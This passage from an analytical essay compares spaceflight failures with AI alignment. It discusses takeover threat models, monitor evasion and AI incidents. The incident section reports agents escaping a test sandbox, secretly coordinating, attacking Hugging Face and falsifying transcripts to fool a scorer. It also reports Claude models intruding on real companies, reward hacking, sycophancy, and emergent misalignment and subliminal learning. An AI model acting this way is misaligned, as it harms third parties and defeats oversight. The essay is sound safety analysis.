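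On its own, this argument doesn't come close to justifying Yudkowsky's confidence that everyone would die. If AI developers failed at the rate in Johnson's later figure for robotic spacecraft, the chance of disaster would be between 5 and 10 percent. That would be a terrible risk to take with everyone's life, but success would still be the most likely outcome.

The odds are worse if more than one critical try has to succeed. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, someone who appears to be Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that AI systems will build their own successors, and that several generations will each have to go right. The commenter roughly estimates a two-thirds chance of success for a single try whose planners are as optimistic as usual. At those odds, two independent tries would both succeed only 44 percent of the time. The commenter puts the overall chance of failure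 at 80 or 90 percent on the companies' current course, mainly because of competition, secrecy and poor understanding of how AI works. The figures are guesses, but the arithmetic shows why someone can think that each step will probably go well and still expect the sequence to fail.

#### Did the agencies buy their failure rate?

The most awkward objection is that a failure rate partly reflects how much people were willing to spend to avoid failure. SpaceX could afford to lose a Starship, so its loss is weak evidence of what SpaceX could have done if it had needed to succeed. In the debate after the launch, one critic of Yudkowsky suggested asking how much more a first-time success would have cost. If it would have cost 10 percent more, the problem is manageable, and if it would have cost twice as much, the problem is serious but far from hopeless. If it would have cost ten times as much, governments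 would have to step in, because no company could bear the cost while its competitors took the cheaper route.

Another participant replied that cutting the chance of failure from 10 percent to 1 percent would take at least ten times the money and time, and that engineers building anything new need to see their first attempts fail. Neither side had data. Crewed missions, on which NASA had much more reason to avoid a loss, failed less often than robotic ones, which gives the critic some support, although two shuttles were still lost with their crews.

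A mistake also need not lead to catastrophe. The wrong constant on the Milstar rocket led directly to the loss, but a mistake in training might only produce an AI that is useless or gives bad advice. For everyone to die, the AI must also be able to take over and choose to do so. To connect the mistake to the catastrophe, Yudkowsky argues in his list that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek resources and get rid of the people who might stop it. If that is wrong, most ordinary mistakes in alignment would be survivable.

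#### The steam engine

A related argument is based on the assumption that alignment is fairly easy, no harder than inventing the steam engine. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said he doesn't expect his field to fail if its only task is to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect.

Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. It had no brakes, because steam pumps had never needed them, and Cugnot allegedly drove it into a wall. An inventor who would die if the first vehicle had a serious fault would have been lucky to survive, even though the problem was well within human ability. Similarly, a method that aligned one AI might fail on its successor because of a fault that developers could fix with some tinkering, if the successor gave them time. Or a company might know exactly how to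 align its AI but skip the work to stay ahead of a rival, in which case the failure would be an accepted hazard.

The missing brakes are a poor example of an unforeseeable fault. Anyone who drove a loaded wagon in 1765 knew it had to stop, so an outside reviewer might well have asked about brakes. A slow trial in an open field would also have revealed the problem. The argument works better for a fault that appears only at full power.

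AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* reports that the first version of a technology usually has little or no practical value. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a few dozen words and failed after three weeks. The first flight across the Atlantic ended with a crash landing in Ireland. The first method of aligning a superintelligence might also work badly. But the first AI to attempt a takeover might be bad at it too, and developers could learn from the attempt.

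### Could developers avoid a critical try?

Carlsmith calls a try critical when AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they chose to. He distinguishes four such situations, and thinks people could avoid some of them even while using very capable AI.

| Situation | What a takeover would require | Prospects for avoiding the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | That AI tries | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single AI |
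| Several AIs could take over by cooperating | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs could take over by seizing power separately within a short time | They act at about the same time, without a plan | Harder still, because blocking communication between them doesn't help |
| Several AIs could take over by seizing power separately over a long time | They act one after another | Easier, because people have time to notice each attempt and respond |

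A company might use one superintelligent AI to guard its computers against another, and a third to check the work of a fourth. No single system could then take over, but the guards and checkers together might be able to. Carlsmith therefore expects that, if development continues unabated, some group of AI systems will eventually be able to take over by cooperating. He suggests studying how to prevent AI systems from coordinating, which he considers neglected, though he doubts that prevention would work on highly superintelligent systems.

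Yudkowsky replies that such an arrangement is one more thing that has to work the first time. If the guards make a deal with each other that leaves people out, there will be no chance to design a better arrangement. He is right that the plan doesn't eliminate the critical try, but Carlsmith doesn't claim that it would in every case. A world where several systems have to fail together is safer than one where a single failure is enough, provided that the failures are independent. Ariane 501's two inertial units failed together because they ran the same software, and AI systems that share training methods could have the same weakness.

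### Would surprises dominate?

In his most pessimistic argument, Yudkowsky compares AI developers with the engineers who build Mars probes. The engineers know the relevant laws of physics almost exactly and can use them to predict how fairly simple parts will behave, but unexpected things still happen to their probes. AI developers have no comparable theory of how their systems think. A superintelligence would also differ from every AI they had tested far more than a spaceflight differs from a test in a vacuum chamber. AI developers should therefore expect more surprises than NASA, any of which might be fatal.

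His main example of a surprise is Mars Observer. He accepts a leaking check valve as the best guess at the cause and treats the loss as the kind of thing that happens when people try something for the first time. But that cause is unproven, and if it is right, the loss better fits the argument about ordinary mistakes. The Atlas V valve that leaked in 2007 would have been a more convincing example.

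Yudkowsky's comparison of what AI developers and engineers know doesn't depend on Mars Observer. He likens AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had plenty of working recipes but couldn't predict what a new one would do, though he allows that nineteenth-century metallurgists would be a politer comparison. He writes that a good aerospace engineer would refuse to use NASA's methods to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing. Engineers using those methods start with a design that should work for well-understood reasons and remove the obstacles one by one, and no such design exists for the virus. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside an AI.

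*An extended rocket alignment analogy* is a bit more hopeful. It argues that a moon shot was impossible until other sciences existed, and that alignment already has part of the basis it needs, though much is missing.

Yudkowsky's list also suggests that many problems will appear late. One such problem is an AI that deceives its developers by appearing aligned. If we knew nothing else, he argues, we might guess that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of all alignment problems. If that guess is right, about half of the problems would first appear in systems that could already hide them.

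#### Working without a theory

One objection is that people often make reliable things before they understand them. Metallurgists, for example, made good steel without knowing its crystal structure. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds that engineers with good enough blueprints don't need to build a bridge a hundred times to know it is safe, and that physicists established before the first nuclear test that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

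These examples support different sides. Steel is an example of progress by trial and error, because metallurgists could break a bad bar and cast another. The bridge and the bomb worked the first time because their designers could do the calculations in advance, and according to the surprise argument, AI developers can't. The essay predicts that developers will eventually find adequate blueprints, but the main danger it describes is that a company will build AGI before then.

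It also argues that developers can often put strict limits on an AI before they know how to make it powerful. For example, AlphaGo became better than any human at the board game Go, but it never started playing chess. A commenter replies that this won't hold for a system meant to be general. AlphaGo could only choose among legal moves in Go, while a general AI is valuable because nobody has to list its moves in advance.

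Direct evidence about how AI systems behave in new situations would be more useful than analogies, and some of it is encouraging. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. The models seem to have learned something more general than the training tasks. Still, none of those tests gave a model a realistic chance to take over, which is the situation that matters.

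#### Many small steps instead of one leap

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describe the task, getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe, as very difficult because of basic features of the problem. In the reply's summary of the book, developers will train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't do much harm. The AI will later have options that training never offered, such as replacing people with puppets that praise it, so training can't have taught it to reject them.

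The reply is that developers don't have to make this leap all at once. They could first train an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. They could then ask it to build a system that is trustworthy on 24-month tasks, and let that system build the next one. Each AI would need to align only a slightly more capable successor, and could put more labour into checking than the AI before it. The first AI wouldn't need to be trustworthy with unlimited power, because its work would closely resemble its training.

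In a passage the reply quotes (p. 190), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. According to the reply, thousands of copies of a trustworthy one-year AI researcher might be enough, and there is no apparent reason why running many copies should make them want to take over.

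Critics in the discussion below the reply think it takes the hardest part for granted, which is judging whether the first AI's alignment research is sound. People are bad at judging work they don't fully understand. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because that was easier than holding it and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An AI could learn to produce convincing but unsound arguments about safety in the same way.

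The chain also turns one large critical try into a series of smaller ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 handovers has a 98 percent chance of preserving alignment. The whole chain then has a 67 percent chance, which rises to 98 percent if each handover has a 99.9 percent chance. The same arithmetic applies to a mission that starts with many fatal mistakes, but it assumes that nobody can repair a bad handover. The small steps are much better than a single leap if developers can usually detect a bad handover and go back a step, but they may only delay the failure if a flawed AI can hide its flaw from everyone who checks it.

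The reply concludes that the book's arguments are compatible with a 10 to 90 percent chance of takeover. One critic objects that a question can seem open only because nobody has worked out the answer. For example, the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139, must be 0 because 10 is one of those numbers, but someone who hasn't noticed this might think any digit is equally likely. The pessimistic reasoning about AI has no step that short, and the critic admits it is less clear.

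### Which space practices would transfer?

Independent review should transfer fairly well from spaceflight to AI. Reviewers from outside a company could look for wrong settings, missing tests and unexplained odd results without needing a theory of how the AI works internally. According to the comment apparently by Kokotajlo, secrecy hinders such review because much of the evidence stays inside the companies and their staff can't discuss it freely with outsiders. Reviewers might then have to rely on the developer's description, as the experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander did.

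Reviewers of an AI would also have less to compare it with. Somebody could have checked the Milstar constant against a memo, but no document lists what each of an AI's internal numbers should be, because training sets them. A reviewer can check the training program, but a correct program may still produce an AI with the wrong goals.

Space engineers learned to be wary of relying on a component's past success, and the same caution could help AI developers. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that an AI that does what people want will usually keep doing so as it becomes more powerful. More advanced versions of ChatGPT could still answer the basic questions that early versions answered. This is good evidence that abilities persist, but weaker evidence about how a model will behave under conditions in which the earlier model was never used. Ariane 4's alignment software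 also had a perfect record until it was reused on the faster Ariane 5. The Ariane board recommended stating the limits of each device, and AI developers could likewise state the tasks, tools and degree of supervision for which they had tested a model.

#### Test as you fly

The hardest practice to transfer to AI is "test as you fly". A rocket behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, so engineers can learn what they need by putting a dummy of the right weight in an astronaut's seat. An AI may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. The long comment under Yudkowsky's essay describes a hypothetical space capsule whose software contains a variable called "is_test", which equals 1 in every test and 0 when astronauts are aboard. The variable influences many other calculations, and engineers can't read the code. They could test the capsule for years and still learn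 little about how it would behave with astronauts aboard.

*Generalization and caution agenda* says the critical change is from supervised to unsupervised work. An AI that secretly cares only about making paperclips would behave well while people were watching and stop when they weren't. A supervised test therefore leaves out the condition that matters most, much as WIRE's engineers never left their circuit switched off for long enough to reveal its fault. The engineers could have left the circuit off for two weeks, but developers who want to observe an unsupervised AI have to supervise it in secret.

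Even if an AI never suspected it was being tested, developers couldn't give it real power to do irreversible harm as an experiment, because they wouldn't survive a bad result. A test with less at stake wouldn't settle the question. Yudkowsky compares it to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they are safe with a billion, when a sensible thief would return the ten. Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the core problem "generalization without room for mistakes", meaning that an AI has to carry its good behaviour over from safe situations to dangerous ones on the first try.

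Some people suggest testing an AI in an isolated virtual world, where a takeover would harm nobody. Others doubt that developers could make the simulation realistic enough to fool the AI and secure enough to contain it. As the Ariane board concluded about its own case, an imperfect test is probably better than none, as long as nobody treats passing it as proof that the AI is safe.

Researchers could avoid part of the difficulty by examining an AI's internal calculations rather than its behaviour. If they saw that it was planning to deceive them, they could stop it before it acted. The comment's author puts much of his remaining hope in such methods. Someone replies that a company which caught one bad model would fear its competitors and carry on until it missed one.

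The requirement may also be less strict than it sounds. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI has to behave safely only on the inputs it actually encounters that give it a chance to go rogue. Developers who keep such chances rare have fewer situations to get right. He admits that this doesn't solve the problem of an AI that pretends to be aligned.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important habit of good engineers is refusing projects they can't do. A nuclear engineer told to control a reactor with nothing but plain water will refuse. NASA could also postpone a launch, and sometimes regretted not doing so. A single AI company can postpone its own system, but this helps only a little if its competitors then build one.

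### Mundane failures can be hopeless, and surprises survivable

Ordinary mistakes led to the permanent loss of Viking 1 and the Milstar satellite. Orion's heat shield and Explorer 1 behaved in ways their engineers did not expect, but the Orion capsule landed safely and Explorer 1's data still led to the discovery of the Van Allen belts.

A margin of safety, along with some luck, saved those missions. People can leave such a margin without knowing what will go wrong. The comment under Yudkowsky's essay describes two ways to do this for AI. Developers can make a try less of a first by running large tests that closely resemble the real situation. They can also make it less critical by monitoring AI systems, adding several layers of backup, and rewarding the systems for cooperating, so that a misaligned AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Either approach would help against both a mistyped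 number and an effect nobody had imagined, although the people who build the tests and the monitoring can make mistakes too.

The best-known disaster in the pessimists' writing would be a foreseen one. Yudkowsky's list describes an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, and many researchers have discussed that danger since. If a company released such an AI, the decisive fact would be that this kind of deception can happen. That fact would fall at the second level of the knowledge test, known to others in the industry and very likely to the company itself, even if nobody had noticed the deception in that particular model. The loss would be an accepted hazard if the company had released the AI without a way to detect the deception, and a process error if it had a way and used it badly.

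## Which kind have AI developers met so far?

AI developers have begun to publish accounts of their own failures, some nearly as detailed as a space agency's. The failures that affected people outside the companies came mostly from process errors and a hazard developers already knew about. The clearest surprises occurred in laboratory experiments and did no damage.

A failure that involves an AI can be a failure of configuration, security or alignment. If engineers connect a test computer to the internet by mistake, they have made a configuration error. If a model gets through a barrier that should have contained it, the company's security has failed. Alignment fails when the model itself pursues something its developers did not intend. One incident can include all three, and each may have a different cause.

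### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

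OpenAI's first explanation was thin, but its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) went much further. The programmer Simon Willison, who had criticized the first explanation (Willison, 2025), wrote that the second resembled a good report on a computer outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward based on whether users had clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

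The automated tests gave good results, and the users in a small trial liked the new version. But no test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Like the new reward, the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so it was unlikely to catch the problem. Only the expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, thought it "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed their impression against the good results and released the update.

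This was a mild alignment failure, since the model did what its rewards had trained it to do and not what OpenAI wanted. It was a first-level process error by the knowledge test. The managers overruled a warning, but nobody had told them the model was sycophantic, so they did not knowingly accept that hazard. The warning was more like the low roll readings before the Milstar launch, which several people noticed but nobody fully explained.

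### An open connection at Anthropic

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers to learn what safeguards it needs. Anthropic often has its Claude models break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations.

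According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic says checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs would have helped expose the problem sooner. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the files for about three months. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

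The connection was a process error much like the wrong unit on Mars Climate Orbiter. Two organizations shared an interface, and nobody checked it against its description.

It is harder to classify what the models did next:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. When it couldn't reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the company was real, and it carried on each time.
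- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded booby-trapped software to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. Then it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

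Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. This fairly describes the open connection and the models that had good reason to think they were in a simulation. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing a real company, although in two of the four runs it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic also has an interest in this classification, because a wrong network setting is easier to fix than a model that disregards evidence it has found. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

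### Rewards that could see the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. This works only if training doesn't reward or punish what the reasoning contains. A model that lost reward whenever it admitted a bad intention could learn to leave out the admission. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed its models to this risk by accident. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

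A technical error gave the program that assigned rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also found a separate, much smaller leak in the training of Opus 4.6. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also accessible when its rewards were assigned, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether its staff should avoid this.

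Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The Titan investigators likewise found nobody responsible for the whole process of preparing flight constants. Redwood thinks someone could have noticed the large leak in a few hours by reading 100 random samples of what the reward program received. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one in 100 is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98 percent. For the small leak, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, the chance would have been at most 1 percent. A better check for small leaks would be to automatically alter the reasoning in many samples and see whether the reward changed.

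These leaks were process errors, and after the first one Anthropic had a warning from its own work. Nobody has shown how much the leaks changed the models' reasoning, and Redwood Research points out that Anthropic relied little on that reasoning in its safety claims. The leaks damaged a way of checking models that developers may need later, but they did not make a model attack anybody.

### Surprises in the laboratory

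Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an unforeseen phenomenon by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that had security holes, without mentioning the holes. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. After the training, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

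In comparison tests, a model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the change. The model that changed seems to have learned something from the implied intention to harm the user.

In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

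Betley's team also checked whether the result was predictable. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. This is better evidence about predictability than we have for the space failures, where analysts had to judge afterwards what people could have foreseen. It does not prove that nobody could have guessed the result. Kundu and colleagues had shown in 2023 that training on the single principle "do what's best for humanity" improved a surprisingly wide range of behaviour, and a reader of that work might have wondered whether bad behaviour could spread in the same way.

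Alex Cloud and colleagues reported another strange effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these sequences, after filtering out anything that was not a number or simple punctuation. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent afterwards. Misalignment passed between models in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, the model trained on them gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

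The trick mostly failed when the two models had different origins, and a short calculation shows why. Let *d* be the small change in internal numbers that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to such changes. If the student starts as a copy of the original model, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If training reduces the squared difference between them, one small step moves the student's internal numbers in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that direction and *d* is the squared length of *Jd*, which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any material, even lists of numbers, tends to pull the student towards the teacher and never pushes it away.

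Subliminal learning resembles the tumbling of Explorer 1 under the knowledge test. Nobody seems to have expected subliminal learning, but someone who asked the right question could have worked out the basic tendency from existing mathematics. Emergent misalignment is closer to the fourth level, since no theory predicted it. Neither strictly meets the definition of an unforeseen phenomenon used for the space cases, because neither had contributed to a known loss. Researchers found both in experiments, and developers could then look for the same effects in their own training.

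### The hazard everyone knew about

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could go in circles hitting the same targets, and never finished the race.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident acknowledges that every leading language model still takes this kind of shortcut. The company has blocked the vast majority of the tricks it has seen, but new ones get through as models become more capable and training tasks more complex. Shortcuts are hard to prevent partly because a user may want them. For example, looking up a published solution is often sensible in ordinary programming, but it is cheating when a model does it in a test.

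*Section 4a*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of the impossible programming problems in one test, and on 20 percent when the instructions told it not to. The older Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent, and on 37.5 percent when told not to. Anthropic also flagged Mythos Preview in about 0.2 percent of training episodes for trying to gain access it had not been given.

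Reward hacking is therefore an accepted hazard. Companies try to reduce it but do not treat it as a reason to stop training. Most known cases did no harm outside the developer's computers. The Taurus rocket's engineers had accepted its jamming valves for a similar reason.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using software tools.) Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do without them.

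The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. But they shared a server called Artifactory, from which they could install software packages.

#### Two months of warnings

The trouble started during training in May, when some agents received tasks they couldn't complete because they couldn't access the files they needed. One left a note on the package server asking for a missing file, other agents found the note, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet access.

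In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A security alarm went off on 27 June. The staff who responded traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Engineers found that the agents had taken it over. The engineers shut it down and blocked the routes the agents had used. The leaders responsible for such incidents did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

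The next day, agents were on the internet again, and soon afterwards they bypassed the network controls through another previously unknown flaw. They had also made a new message board. The research model had been partly trained while the old board and internet access were available, and OpenAI thinks training reinforced this sort of improvised contact. The engineers' repair to the server probably did not undo what the model had learned.

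From 10 to 13 July, the agents used login credentials left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code there and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July, after another alarm, that the intruders were probably its own agents. By then the agents had also broken further into OpenAI's research systems.

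According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says some of these signs are clearer in hindsight. That is true of a stray note on a server in May, but hardly of the events of 27 June and 5 July, when staff knew what the agents had done.

#### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task, and that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research reached this conclusion after six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) had reported in July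 that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's own report in August still described them as trying to find the solutions online.

The agents attacked another company because they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them if they had obtained the answer in the wrong way. They were trying to defeat that check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built it, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

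Impossible tasks seem to have pushed the agents towards cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators think that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be done as specified, because the flaw each one involves doesn't let anybody break in.

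OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them joined the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and gave out assignments. Some volunteered for experiments that would gather information for the others but probably ruin their own test. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or wrong, but took part anyway. At least one judged it malicious and refused.

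The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one command while running another. These were small trials, and the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, but the investigators were reading the same records.

#### Which parts were lapses?

Much of the incident consists of process errors at the first level of the knowledge test. OpenAI's staff knew by late May that agents had found a way to communicate and to reach the internet, and by 5 July that agents had taken over the server. The people who could have stopped the tests either did not learn of this or were not persuaded by it. The advice to let the test continue on 27 June looks more like an accepted hazard if the people who gave it understood the danger, and more like an oversight if they did not.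 It is unclear from OpenAI's report whether they understood it.

The flaw that let the agents out in July was new to OpenAI and to the server's maker, but it was only a weak surprise. Engineers know that large programs contain undiscovered flaws, and OpenAI was running the test to find out how well its models could exploit them. Two weeks earlier, the agents had already demonstrated the decisive fact, that a barrier made of ordinary software might not hold a model with that skill.

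Cheating was also predictable, and people had warned for years that capable systems might seek access they were not given or cooperate with one another against their developers' wishes. The scale still surprised the investigators. One had expected that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers, but had not expected them to make sacrifices for the group or tamper with transcripts.

The agents' cooperation is the strongest candidate for an unforeseen phenomenon. They were working on separate tasks and had no official way to talk to one another. OpenAI suspects that the habit spread from training that rewarded models for working together through an approved tool. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the message board when the first notes appeared in May. By July, though, OpenAI had seen one grow, watched agents use it to take over a server, and restarted the tests. The company knew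 about the danger by then, but its procedures were too slow to account for it.

OpenAI's own evidence suggests that the conditions behind the incident were not as rare as the company says. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, similar behaviour had appeared in unrelated training runs, and the model had tried to probe its surroundings more often as one of those runs went on.

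### A release that OpenAI called off

The failure of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because OpenAI found it before the model's public release. In September 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

The hazard was the same one that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, but this time a test revealed it and managers acted on the result. Their response is the closest AI equivalent to engineers taking a rocket off the launch pad after a bad reading. By contrast, they had released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite their testers' doubts. The test also showed that a model could still exceed its authority in September, after OpenAI had spent two months trying to prevent this.

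### The cases side by side

| Case | What failed | Who knew the decisive fact beforehand? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Alignment | OpenAI, which had discussed sycophancy but did not test for it | Process error |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Configuration, and partly alignment | Anthropic and Irregular could have checked the connection | Process error |
| Rewards exposed to reasoning, disclosed 2026 | A safety check | Anthropic, after the first leak | Process error |
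| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Alignment, in an experiment | Apparently nobody | Surprise without a loss |
| Subliminal learning, 2025 | Alignment, in an experiment | Nobody, though existing mathematics implied the tendency | Surprise without a loss |
| Reward hacking, since at least 2016 | Alignment | The whole field | Accepted hazard |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Security and alignment | OpenAI staff, from late May | Process error and accepted hazard, with cooperation that was perhaps unforeseen in May |
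| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Alignment, in internal tests | OpenAI, from its tests | Known hazard, caught before release |

Eight cases are too few for percentages, and they were selected for different reasons. Researchers published the two laboratory surprises because they were surprising, while the companies investigated the others because something had gone wrong. A count of surprises would therefore mostly depend on who wrote about which cases.

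Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic found its three break-ins only when it searched its old records, and a developer that never searched would have nothing to report. Wijk and colleagues were independent and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential material from their report. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI had responded, so the account of the root causes is still OpenAI's. They had far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it may have made errors they missed, or described the agents too charitably.

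METR had called for more than this in July 2026, shortly before its staff went to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wanted independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. NASA, too, at first let the Starliner programme investigate itself.

The table is weakest as a guide to more capable systems. In every case, people could shut the model down or restore an earlier version, then study what happened. The cases show which mistakes AI companies make, but they help little in estimating how often a mistake would be fatal if nobody could correct it.

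### What the developers changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it would test new versions for sycophancy and that bad behaviour could block a release even when the model's metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to feedback from people who talk to a model before launch, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Most of these measures apply to any fault in how a model behaves, though the sycophancy test is limited to that one fault.

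Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans to monitor test records continuously and examine its outside testers more carefully, and suggests telling models clearly which systems are in bounds. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. That halt covered only the riskier environments, according to the company's statement of 31 August.

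OpenAI removed the package server from its research environment and stopped training the research model and its derivatives. High-risk code must now run in a stricter enclosure behind two separate layers of network controls, so one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. This protects against surprises as well as mistakes, as long as the layers don't share a weakness.

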